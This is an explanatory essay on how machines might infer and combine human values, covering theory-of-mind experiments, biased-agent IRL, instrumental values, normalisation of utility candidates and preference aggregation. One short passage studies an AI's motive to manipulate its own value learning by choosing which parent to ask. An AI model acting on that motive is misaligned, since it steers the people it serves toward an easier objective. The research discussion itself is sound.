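Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want *theory of mind*. *Bayesian theory of mind* is the hypothesis that people do this roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, by asking which beliefs and desires would make the observed behaviour sensible.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reported an early test that covered only goals. In one experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants judged which goal the alien was heading for. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien take several routes to one goal and predicted its route from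 a new starting point.

The researchers compared these judgments with four models. Three of them inverted a planning model, much as Bayesian IRL does, but with different assumptions about goals. The fourth was a simple rule that looked only at the alien's latest movement. The correlations with human judgments were as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Assumption about the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
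|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its latest movement reveals its goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, because most paths clearly pointed to one goal. Cases in which the alien walked round a wall with a gap in it were more revealing. An alien heading for goal B would have saved time by going through the gap, so once it had gone round, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest step fitted both equally well. The planning models reproduced this judgment, but the simple rule didn't. However, no single assumption about goals worked best in all three experiments, so these results support inverse planning in general more than any particular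 version of it.

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the models never had to infer a belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added belief inference with a story about food trucks. A student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck parked nearby. A building hides the only other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he most wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck ever appears, and that he had wrongly thought one might be in the far spot.

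The 2017 model reaches the same conclusion. It combines each possible set of desires with each possible set of initial beliefs, updates the beliefs with what the student can see from his position, and gives every step a small penalty. It assumes the student chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

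Removing parts of the model lowered its correlation with the ratings. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A version with no penalty for walking had correlations of 0.75 and 0.10. A rule based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, did worst on desires, at 0.62, but did as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a customer's route and had to work out where three food carts stood. The full model's correlation was 0.91, and those of the alternatives ranged from 0.46 to 0.63.

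These high correlations measure agreement between a model and a group of observers. The experiments show how people attribute values to others, but not whether the attributions are true. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no real student whose food preferences could be compared with the observers' ratings. They also fitted $\beta$ to those ratings and left out five scenarios that no rational student would have produced.

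Baker and colleagues raise the related worry that observers may be right to assume people plan efficiently when walking to lunch, but may make the same assumption in areas where people plan badly. This would explain why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising. A machine that copied human judgments about other people's values would copy this mistake too.

*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes Bayesian theory of mind as the mainstream way to model uncertainty in the field. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) still inverts a planning model to infer goals and beliefs, as the food-truck study did.

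### Putting biases into the likelihood

If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, most IRL programs would infer that they value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to avoid this conclusion by building human error into the likelihood, in the form of false beliefs and *time-inconsistency*, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them.

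They modelled time-inconsistency with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If $k$ is 1 and the delay is measured in days, a person offered \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow takes the \$100, because tomorrow's \$110 is worth only \$55 to them today. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, they prefer the \$110, since $110/32$ is more than $100/31$. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100. The ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ never produces such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

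Evans and his co-authors describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose a donut gives her 10 points of pleasure on arrival and 8 of regret one step later, for a total of 2. The café gives her 2 points on arrival and 6 one step later, for a total of 8. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five. With $k$ at 1, the donut is worth $10/4 - 8/5 = 0.9$ and the café $2/6 + 6/7 \approx 1.2$, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth $10 - 8/2 = 6$ and the café, now two steps away, only $2/3 + 6/4 \approx 2.2$, so she goes in.

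Alice is *naive*: she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. A model that allows only for random error can't explain either path well, because Alice's is inefficient whichever place she prefers and Beth's is longer than necessary.

The program computes a joint posterior over a person's utilities, beliefs, impatience, amount of random error, and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent over time). If Alice is naive, her path implies that she values the café more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donut.

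The program of Evans and colleagues differed most clearly from a rational model in the case of a person who went to the donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. A model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as random error. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. On this reading, the person took the long route to avoid temptation and gave in to it on the two donut trips.

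When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. With so few judges, this is hardly distinguishable from an even split, and the program's 0.59 is also a weak conclusion. But neither the program nor the judges simply concluded that the person valued most what they chose most often.

Other experiments tested how people explain such choices. After seeing two earlier trips to the vegetarian café, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's detour and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. When people lacked that background and false beliefs were possible, they gave other explanations, such as Alice not knowing about a nearer donut shop, or Beth setting out for a noodle shop, finding it closed and settling for the café. The program's three most plausible explanations for each path matched people's. It ranked time-inconsistency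 below false beliefs and simple preferences, because time-inconsistency explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

The program can find only the biases that its designers put in. If the person went to the donut shop to see a friend who works there, no combination of impatience and false belief correctly explains the visit. Designers also can't leave the choice of biases to the data, because behaviour alone can't separate people's biases from their values. Evans and his co-authors had no independent record of what anyone preferred, so they used human judgments as the standard. They list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

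### Values that people never show

Even if a machine had a perfect model of people's biases, their behaviour would reveal only a small part of what they value. For example, most people would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever made a choice that shows this. The *value generalisation problem* is how to infer values that people have never shown. A machine's model could match a person's values on every outcome where they have revealed them and still be wrong about all the others. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A music player needs to predict only which songs someone will like, but a machine that could cause new kinds of catastrophe would also need to predict how people would value those outcomes.

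One solution is to predict a person's preferences statistically from those of similar people, as Spotify does when it predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard. In de Font-Reaulx's view, this works less well for choices that depend on someone's personal circumstances, and fails for outcomes that have never occurred. Some researchers use language models to infer users' preferences. The scorpion example is now easy for these models because people have written plenty about scorpions, but unprecedented outcomes remain harder.

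De Font-Reaulx's own solution, which he first presented at a workshop in 2023, relies on the links between values. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Someone who has never seen her get vaccinated can predict that she will want the vaccination if they know that she dislikes flu and thinks the vaccine works. Someone who sees her get vaccinated can also infer that she dislikes flu. Philosophers call a value *instrumental* if it serves another value and *intrinsic* if the person holds it for its own sake.

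For an outcome $o$ that affects other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the proposed formula is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $V(o)$ is the total value that a person places on $o$, and $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value. The impact on $x$ is the expected value of what happens with respect to $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the same quantity if $o$ doesn't occur. It simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big(V(x) - V(\neg x)\big)\big(P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big)$$

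where $\neg$ means "not". Suppose that Miriam values having flu at $-100$ and not having it at 0. She thinks that her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The impact is $-100 \times (0.04 - 0.10) = 6$, so if she is indifferent to the injection itself, the vaccination is worth 6 to her. If she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A machine could also predict what she would think of a new nasal spray that cuts the risk to 2%. Once she believed that it worked, she would value it at 8.

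The probabilities have to describe causes. Old people may be more likely than young people both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, which could make the vaccine look harmful in a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The full version of the formula therefore uses the probability of flu if someone vaccinated Miriam and changed nothing else about her. The sum should include only direct effects. If flu makes Miriam miss work, the value of having flu already includes the missed work, so listing it separately would count it twice.

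These probabilities are Miriam's own. If she thinks the vaccine raises her risk of flu to 15%, its value to her is $-5$, although she dislikes flu as much as ever. A machine with better information could put the true probabilities into the formula and get 6. The paper leaves open which number the machine should act on, and gives the harder case of someone who smokes because they wrongly think smoking hardly affects their health. Ben would presumably be glad if a machine swapped his can for tuna, but a smoker may not be glad if it hid their cigarettes.

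De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL misses these links. A program that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and so learn nothing about flu. This criticism is a little unfair to Bayesian IRL, which can also consider a reward for staying healthy and work out that vaccination is a good way to get it. But the program can't tell from one vaccination which explanation is right, and most IRL programs would plan with the true risks of flu instead of the risks Miriam believes in.

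Confusing the two kinds of value can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with no reward. Occasionally it reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there it can move to the goal, where it receives a large reward. It then returns to the ordinary state.

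Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, so an agent that keeps completing the cycle earns about 1 point per step. Now suppose a program has observed people valuing the intermediate state for what it leads to, and has wrongly given the state itself a reward of 5 points. Staying there forever appears to earn 5 points per step, so the agent stays and gives up the roughly 1 point per step it would have earned from the cycle. With these numbers, any learned reward for the intermediate state above about 1 point, or 1% of the reward for the goal, is enough to cause this.

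A common way of learning rewards makes this error. It asks people to compare short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the rewards within each stretch. If people also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to, the program treats that expectation as reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant, which completely confuses means with ends. They proved serious harm only for the three-state task, but they expect similar trouble wherever the goal is rare and the agent can easily linger on the way to it. Their result supports representing instrumental links explicitly, but it also means that a machine that gets the links only roughly right may do no better than one that ignores them.

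The instrumental solution works less well for values that people hold for their own sake. Some people care whether tigers survive, although they will never see one and their lives would be much the same if tigers died out. The impact terms are then close to zero, leaving $r(o)$, which the formula cannot predict. Similarly, a machine could work out that a pill that removes grief would help a widow sleep and return to work. But whether she would want the pill depends on whether she values grieving for her husband for its own sake, which she may never have had to decide.

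The paper argues that human values aren't irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience evidence that the brain computes expected value in a common currency. But a common currency doesn't limit how many things people value intrinsically. The paper's strongest examples, scorpions and catastrophes, involve threats to health and survival, which we already know nearly everyone wants. Instrumental reasoning works well in these cases, but a machine would still need evidence about the person in the tiger example.

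### Does motivation pass through a bottleneck?

If people have many intrinsic values, a machine may need an enormous amount of evidence to learn them all. According to an argument from an online forum, learning them is feasible only if human motivation passes through a bottleneck. A person might care about a thousand things, but the brain would compress them into perhaps ten signals before they affected behaviour. A machine would then need to learn only those ten or so signals. The compression would also lose information, which might explain why people are so inconsistent.

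The argument uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns tasks such as driving by watching an expert. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as whether the car has crashed or is in the middle lane. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program will do nearly as well as the expert, falling short by at most $\epsilon$, if it sees this many demonstrations:

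$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.05, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features about 120 million. According to the forum argument, a machine could never learn values with a thousand dimensions but might learn values with ten.

The formula doesn't support this conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is *sufficient*, and far fewer may be enough, as they were for PAC-EIG. Abbeel and Ng also guarantee only that the program will perform about as well as the expert, and they point out that it may never recover the expert's true reward function. The formula therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to learn someone's values.

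Even the steep growth with $k$ comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng required the combined error across all the features to be small, so each feature needs a more precise estimate as the number of features grows. But they also assumed that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, which means the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. The precision needed for each feature therefore doesn't have to increase with the number of features. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) uses this kind of estimate and needs $18\log(2k/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples. These samples are single states rather than whole demonstrations, so the growth can be compared with Abbeel and Ng's but the totals can't. Going from ten features to a thousand multiplies the older requirement by about 177 and the newer one by less than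 2.

Human motivation may still pass through a bottleneck, and the forum argument suggests a way to test this. If values have about ten dimensions, a program that learns from people's answers to questions about values should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. But both formulas assume that someone has already listed the features. Engineers can do this for driving, but finding the features is much of the problem for human values. Even if we knew there were only ten, we would still have to find out what they were.

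Supporters of the bottleneck idea cite language models where a single direction in the internal activity seems to separate good conduct from bad across many subjects. One critic replied that these models probably also have a direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number.

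## Meta-utility: what to maximise when unsure which values are right

Even a machine that infers someone's values well will usually have to act before it is certain of them. *Meta-utility* is the quantity it maximises while uncertain. In the simplest case, meta-utility is the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities.

Some writers instead use "meta" for a person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Averaging deals with the machine's ignorance, so a machine that knew everything about the smoker wouldn't need it, but the smoker's preferences would still conflict.

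### Averaging over a pool of utility functions

Dewey's 2011 proposal gives an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, in a passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry on an online forum, quotes. Let $h$ be everything the machine has seen and done so far, and $h'$ a complete history that might follow. The machine chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\,U(h')$$

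The inner sum is the meta-utility of one possible future. It adds up how good that future would be according to each utility function $U$ in the pool, weighted by the probability of $U$ given the evidence. The outer sum weights the meta-utility of each future by how likely the action is to bring that future about.

Suppose the parents ask a household robot to clear out the attic, and it finds a box of old papers. There is a 90% chance that the papers are junk to them, in which case throwing the box away is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 5. There is a 10% chance that they treasure the papers as letters from a dead grandfather, in which case throwing the box away is worth $-200$ and keeping it is worth 5. The meta-utility of throwing the box away is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$, and that of keeping it is 5, so the robot keeps the box.

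Dewey's formula uses the probabilities the machine would hold in the future it is considering, which matters when it could find out more. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver someone's sandwich to their home or workplace. Suppose each is equally likely to be right, the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and checking first subtracts 1. The drone can expect 5 without checking and 9 if it checks, because it will then know where to go. A drone that judged the plan to check first by its present even odds would score it at $5 - 1 = 4$ and never check.

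The same feature can give a machine a motive to influence what it learns. Suppose one parent would tell the robot vacuum to keep the floor clean, which it can do perfectly for a score of 10, and the other would tell it to keep quiet, which it can do only well enough to score 6. If the robot treats whichever answer it gets as settling what the family wants, it will ask the first parent. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this motive and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't.

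The problem doesn't arise in ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact. The woman with the dead lamp may become more or less sure of a power cut when she looks at the fridge, but she can't expect in advance to become more sure, because her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she is to reach each, average out to her prior. The robot that picks which parent to ask can predict which way its probabilities will move, so it isn't treating the answer as evidence about something already settled. But people's values aren't completely settled either, and the LessWrong entry lists a machine's ability to change them as a challenge for value learning.

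### The missing common unit

The robot kept the box because of the $-200$. If the designer had divided both numbers under the "treasured letters" hypothesis by ten, they would be $-20$ and $0.5$. Throwing the box away would then have a meta-utility of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, and keeping it would have $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 4.55$, so the robot would throw the box away.

Nothing about the parents has changed, because a utility function represents someone's choices, including choices between gambles, equally well after multiplication by any positive number. Someone who treasures the letters would behave identically under either set of numbers, so no record of rational choices could show which set is right. Adding a constant is harmless, because it changes the average for every option by the same amount. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes each candidate as a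 whole class of equivalent functions, so a weighted sum of two candidates has no meaning until someone picks a representative from each class.

Under Boltzmann rationality with a fixed $\beta$, the data provide some evidence about the scale of a person's rewards, because someone whose rewards are ten times smaller should make many more mistakes. But this makes consistency the measure of importance. Someone who never gets their coffee order wrong but often loses their temper with their child would appear to care more about the coffee. If $\beta$ can vary from one hypothesis to another, the data can't determine the scale, since only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects the likelihood.

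The usual remedy is to *normalise*, which means rescaling every candidate so that some statistic comes out the same for all of them. The choice of statistic matters. Suppose a machine has to book dinner for someone at one of ten restaurants. With probability 0.6, the person likes only the steakhouse. With probability 0.4, they like any of the five vegetarian places. On each hypothesis, a restaurant they like scores 1 and any other scores 0. Four methods that *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses give these results:

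| Method | Statistic set to 1 for each candidate | Steakhouse | Vegetarian place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Best option minus worst | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean-max | Best option minus the average | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Variance | Variance across options | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two random picks | 3.33 | 0.80 |

Mean-max picks a vegetarian place because someone who likes half the restaurants has less to gain over a random booking, so the method scales their preferences up more. Variance and mean difference favour the steakhouse because the utilities of a candidate that is indifferent between nine of the ten options have little spread, so these methods scale them up more.

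Each method has a drawback. Min-max lets the worst possible outcome affect the scale even if nobody would ever choose it. The same post questions whether the worst case should matter at all and raises the concern that counting it invites extortion. If someone makes a new catastrophe possible, every other difference under that candidate shrinks. Mean-max has an intuitive rationale, since it gives each candidate an equal chance to pull the outcome away from a random one. But *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out that nobody has properly defined the "random policy". If ten restaurants that the person dislikes on either hypothesis are added, the mean-max scores become 0.63 for the steakhouse and 0.53 for a vegetarian place, so the machine switches its booking to the steakhouse because of places nobody would go to.

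*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance on the grounds that it most plausibly gives every candidate an "equal say". Variance also depends on which options are on the list and how much each counts. A more basic objection to equal say applies to all four methods. The attic example has only two options, so each method makes the gap between them the same size under both hypotheses. The robot then follows whichever hypothesis is more probable and throws the box away. A designer who wanted it to keep the box wanted the hypothesis with more at stake to count for more, and normalisation removes that difference in stakes.

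Another approach is to measure value in something that is worth the same under every hypothesis. One could ask how many hours the parents would work to get the box back if they treasured it, and how many they would work to free the space if they didn't. If the answers are 205 and 5, the original numbers were right. This seems to me the best option for one person and everyday stakes, and it needs no arbitrary list of outcomes. It stops working when the hypotheses disagree about how much the unit is worth. If a person is unsure whether their own comfort matters much compared with the suffering of strangers, an hour of their free time is worth different amounts under the two views.

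### Why averaging is not caution

Averaging made the robot keep the box only because a large loss had a fairly high probability. If the chance that the parents treasure the papers were 2% instead of 10%, throwing them away would score $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 200 = 5.8$, which beats the 5 for keeping them. At any probability below about 2.4%, the robot would risk destroying something irreplaceable to gain a little space.

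Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that, once no more evidence is coming, a machine that averages over candidate reward functions is no more hesitant than one that is certain of the average reward. Averaging also cannot protect anything that every candidate leaves out.

Other rules build in caution. The *worst-case* rule gives each option the lowest score it receives under any candidate, which is $-200$ for throwing the box away and 5 for keeping it. This ignores probabilities, so a hypothesis with one chance in a billion counts as much as one that is nearly certain. In a large pool, almost anything the robot could do, including nothing, will score badly under some candidate. The rule also needs the candidates' scores to share a common zero point as well as a common unit. Adding 300 to both scores under the "treasured letters" hypothesis makes no difference to averaging, but it changes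 them to 100 and 305. The worst score is then 10 for throwing the box away and 5 for keeping it, so the rule now favours throwing the letters away.

A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the posterior, as QVIRL did with the worst tenth of its reward functions. With a 2% chance that the parents treasure the papers, the worst tenth for throwing them away consists of that 2% and another 8% in which the papers are junk. The average is $(0.02 \times -200 + 0.08 \times 10)/0.1 = -32$, so the robot keeps the box. It would do so until the chance fell below 0.24%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. The drawback is that the robot will keep a lot of junk, and someone has to decide how much junk is acceptable to save one box of letters.

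Averaging has the opposite fault when the stakes are enormous. If losing the letters scored $-2$ million, one chance in 400,000 that the parents treasured them would be enough to decide the matter. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, acknowledge that averaging is prone to it and leave the problem open. Normalisation limits fanaticism by capping how much any one candidate can have at stake, but the cap also gives real catastrophes less weight.

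### Preferences about preferences

People have their own ways of settling conflicts between their values, and several researchers have tried to use these instead of a rule the designer picks. This requires inferring higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which ends to have. De Font-Reaulx's inference instead uses links from a means to an end, such as from vaccination to avoiding flu.

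June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI is the most ambitious attempt. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* as a complete definition, in code, of the goal an ethical AI should have. The program takes a model of a person's brain and looks for the decision procedure the brain implements. This procedure must match the brain's causal workings, compress its behaviour well, and make the person appear as coherent and rational as possible. It includes both desires and standards for deciding what to value.

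The program then works out what the person would value if they met those standards better. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the method. The program simulates every possible continuation of the person's life and combines the resulting utility functions, giving more weight to continuations that are likely, in which the decisions are good by the person's own standards, and in which the person is still recognisably the same. It then combines the result with everyone else's.

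Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so nobody can run the program. Ku reported automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. A definition precise enough to criticise is still useful. One reader asked how the program could tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. The difficulty then becomes finding those standards, which are no easier to observe than the values. Another reader noticed that the method ranked outcomes without giving them numbers, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that it would have to rank gambles too. That would supply numbers for each person, but their units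 would still be undefined.

In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a critic also questioned whether a brain contains enough information to determine its goals. The critic described a thermostat whose spring opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell from the spring whether the thermostat's "goal" is to warm or cool the room, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that people refer to things outside their heads by reasoning about the causes of what they sense, and that this reasoning is in the brain. Another critic was uneasy about how much moral philosophy the design assumes. Ku accepted that the design might be brittle and suggested checking whether the theory in the machine matches what people mean by "ought".

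Armstrong's less idealised proposal starts with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations in a person's own mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. A machine would collect these with short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, because a long enough conversation can create preferences that weren't there. It would then extend the preferences to new situations, weight each by its intensity and add them up. The person's preferences about preferences would change the weights.

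Suppose a smoker's desire for cigarettes has a weight of 3 and their desire for health a weight of 2, so the sum favours smoking. If they also wish they didn't want cigarettes, and this wish cuts the first weight to 1, the sum favours stopping. But a wish that cut the weight only to 2.5 would still leave smoking ahead, and no fact about the smoker obviously determines which figure is right. Armstrong describes the result as something people construct and accepts that some of the choices are arbitrary. He aims for an adequate outcome and hopes that different reasonable choices will all avoid disaster.

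That hope is hard to assess without a working system. Armstrong expects standard machine learning to extend partial preferences to new situations, but one reader objected that he valued conscious experiences and had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. The method also has no settled way to handle preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to reject any account of one's values that a machine produces. Armstrong suspects that nearly everyone has a weak form of that wish. He does not try to correct bad values, so the utility function synthesised for a bigot will be bigoted.

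Psychologists have studied how people acquire such standards. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models a moral theory as a set of weights on other people's welfare. The weights are tied to general principles, such as favouring family or counting everyone equally, so they apply even to people the learner has never met. The learner infers the weights from other people's choices by *hierarchical* Bayesian inference, in which evidence about one case changes the probabilities of the principles, and so the predictions for other cases.

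For instance, a child sees a woman help her brother when she could have helped two strangers by the same amount each. If she counts family three times as much as strangers, helping her brother is worth 3 and helping the strangers is worth 2. If she counts everyone equally, the values are 1 and 2. With equal priors on these two hypotheses and $\beta$ at 1, her choice raises the probability that she favours family from 0.50 to 0.73, and the probability that she would help her sister over two strangers from 0.50 to 0.61, even though the child has never seen her with her sister.

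After learning what others value, the child still has to decide what to value. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors propose two *meta-values*. *External alignment* means adopting the values of the people one cares about. If a child's parents give strangers weights of 0.2 and 0.6 and the child cares about both equally, the child might settle on 0.4. Over generations this averages out differences within a society, but it can never produce a weight above 0.6, so it can't explain why attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within a generation. *Internal alignment* means adjusting one's principles to fit one's feelings about particular people. Someone who becomes friends with one foreigner may come to give more weight to foreigners in general.

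Of the three proposals, only this one explicitly explains how moral views change. But Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues explored it mostly in simulations, and it assumes that a single number can measure each person's welfare. It is also a theory of how people learn, and internal alignment can just as easily turn someone against all foreigners after a bad experience with one. A machine that copied the process would need a further reason to think the change was an improvement.

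### Many people at once

A machine that serves many people has to combine their values even if it knows each person's perfectly. Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (2015) gives a definition that covers both inferring preferences and combining them. *Preference utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences in total. Economists usually formalise it by starting with a list of people and their utility functions. Oesterheld starts with only a model of physics, a *cellular automaton*, which is a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules, and any pattern of cells in it might be an agent.

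For a pattern $s$ and a utility function $u$, the posterior $P(u \mid s)$ is proportional to $P(s \mid u)\,P(u)$. The likelihood $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen $s$. This probability is low if many other patterns would promote $u$ equally well. For example, a rock doesn't count as wanting entropy to increase, because entropy increases with or without the rock. The prior $P(u)$ favours simple utility functions, which rules out contrived ones that happen to fit. The welfare of the pattern, given the world's whole history $w$, is $\sum_u P(u \mid s)\,u(w)$, and the machine should maximise total welfare over all patterns at all times.

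The welfare formula is the same as Dewey's average, but Oesterheld interprets it differently. For Dewey, the machine is uncertain about which utility function is right. Oesterheld holds that a physical object has no true utility function behind the probabilities, so the average is its welfare. This avoids the awkward question of what the machine is uncertain about, but it makes people's welfare depend on the priors, which Oesterheld calls ultimately subjective. The total can also be infinite or depend on the order in which the terms are added.

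Oesterheld openly sets aside the question of units. The utility functions $u$ and $2u$ fit a person's preferences equally well, but $2u$ counts twice as much in the total. *Statistical normalization methods* treats this as formally the same problem as comparing hypotheses about one person, and the same remedies are available. Oesterheld mentions one of them, restricting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1. Among people, this restriction creates two problems that don't arise among a machine's hypotheses about one person. Someone with mild preferences gets as much influence as someone who is desperate, and anyone can gain influence by reporting every option as either perfect or terrible.

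Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an advanced AI should not have a utility function, because some objectives can't be reduced to one another. He bases the argument on impossibility theorems from ethics, which show that certain sets of plausible principles can't all hold at once. Such theorems rule out a formula that satisfies everyone's intuitions, but a machine would still have to make trade-offs, since any act it chooses will favour some objectives over others.

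Recent experiments keep people's differences visible instead of adding them up. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means in a given setting from how much each person cares about it. If $R_i(s,a)$ measures how well an action serves value $i$, then person $j$ has the reward function

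$$R^{(j)}(s,a) = \sum_i w_{ji}\,R_i(s,a)$$

with weights $w_{ji}$ that add up to 1. One of their two simulations has drivers choosing routes on a network modelled on Shanghai's roads. The weights are hard to learn there because the values are correlated. If the quickest road is also the safest, taking it doesn't show which of the two the driver cares about.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups. Simulated people compare two courses of action, saying which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The program uses the first kind of answer to learn a shared meaning for each value, and the second to group people who weight the values similarly. In one task, 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights balanced professional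 practice against saving lives at all costs. The program found four or five groups, and its reward functions matched about 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences in new comparisons. In a driving task with three values, 28 people and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and matched about 91%. It was worst at learning the meaning of "comfort", with 75% agreement.

These results are good, but the problem was easier than the real one. The simulated people all meant the same thing by each value, whereas many political arguments are about what fairness means. The program also produces a separate policy for each group. That works for a route planner, which can give each driver a different road, but not for a fire brigade that has only one engine and must choose which fire to send it to.

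Szabo and Modgil give each moral theory a *credence*, which represents the share of people who support it, and usually choose the action with the highest average score across theories. They propose adjusting the credences to the circumstances. In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either a store of insulin, which many patients may need if the blockade lasts, or an unconscious patient in another room. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, has a credence of 0.6 and favours saving the insulin, while a rule-based theory with a credence of 0.4 favours saving the patient.

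The robot can't predict well how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 when it judges the left room. Multiplying the credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the rule-based theory by reliability gives 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. A more cautious version takes the smaller of credence and reliability, so that a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other, and gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. Both theories are fully reliable for the right room, so the credences there stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

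Under utilitarianism, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under the rule-based theory, they score 0 and 3. With the cautious version, the left room gets 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have done so without any adjustment, because the right room would have scored 1.2 and the left room 0.6. The outcome depends on the score of 3, and the example includes no reason for counting a broken rule three times as much as the insulin.

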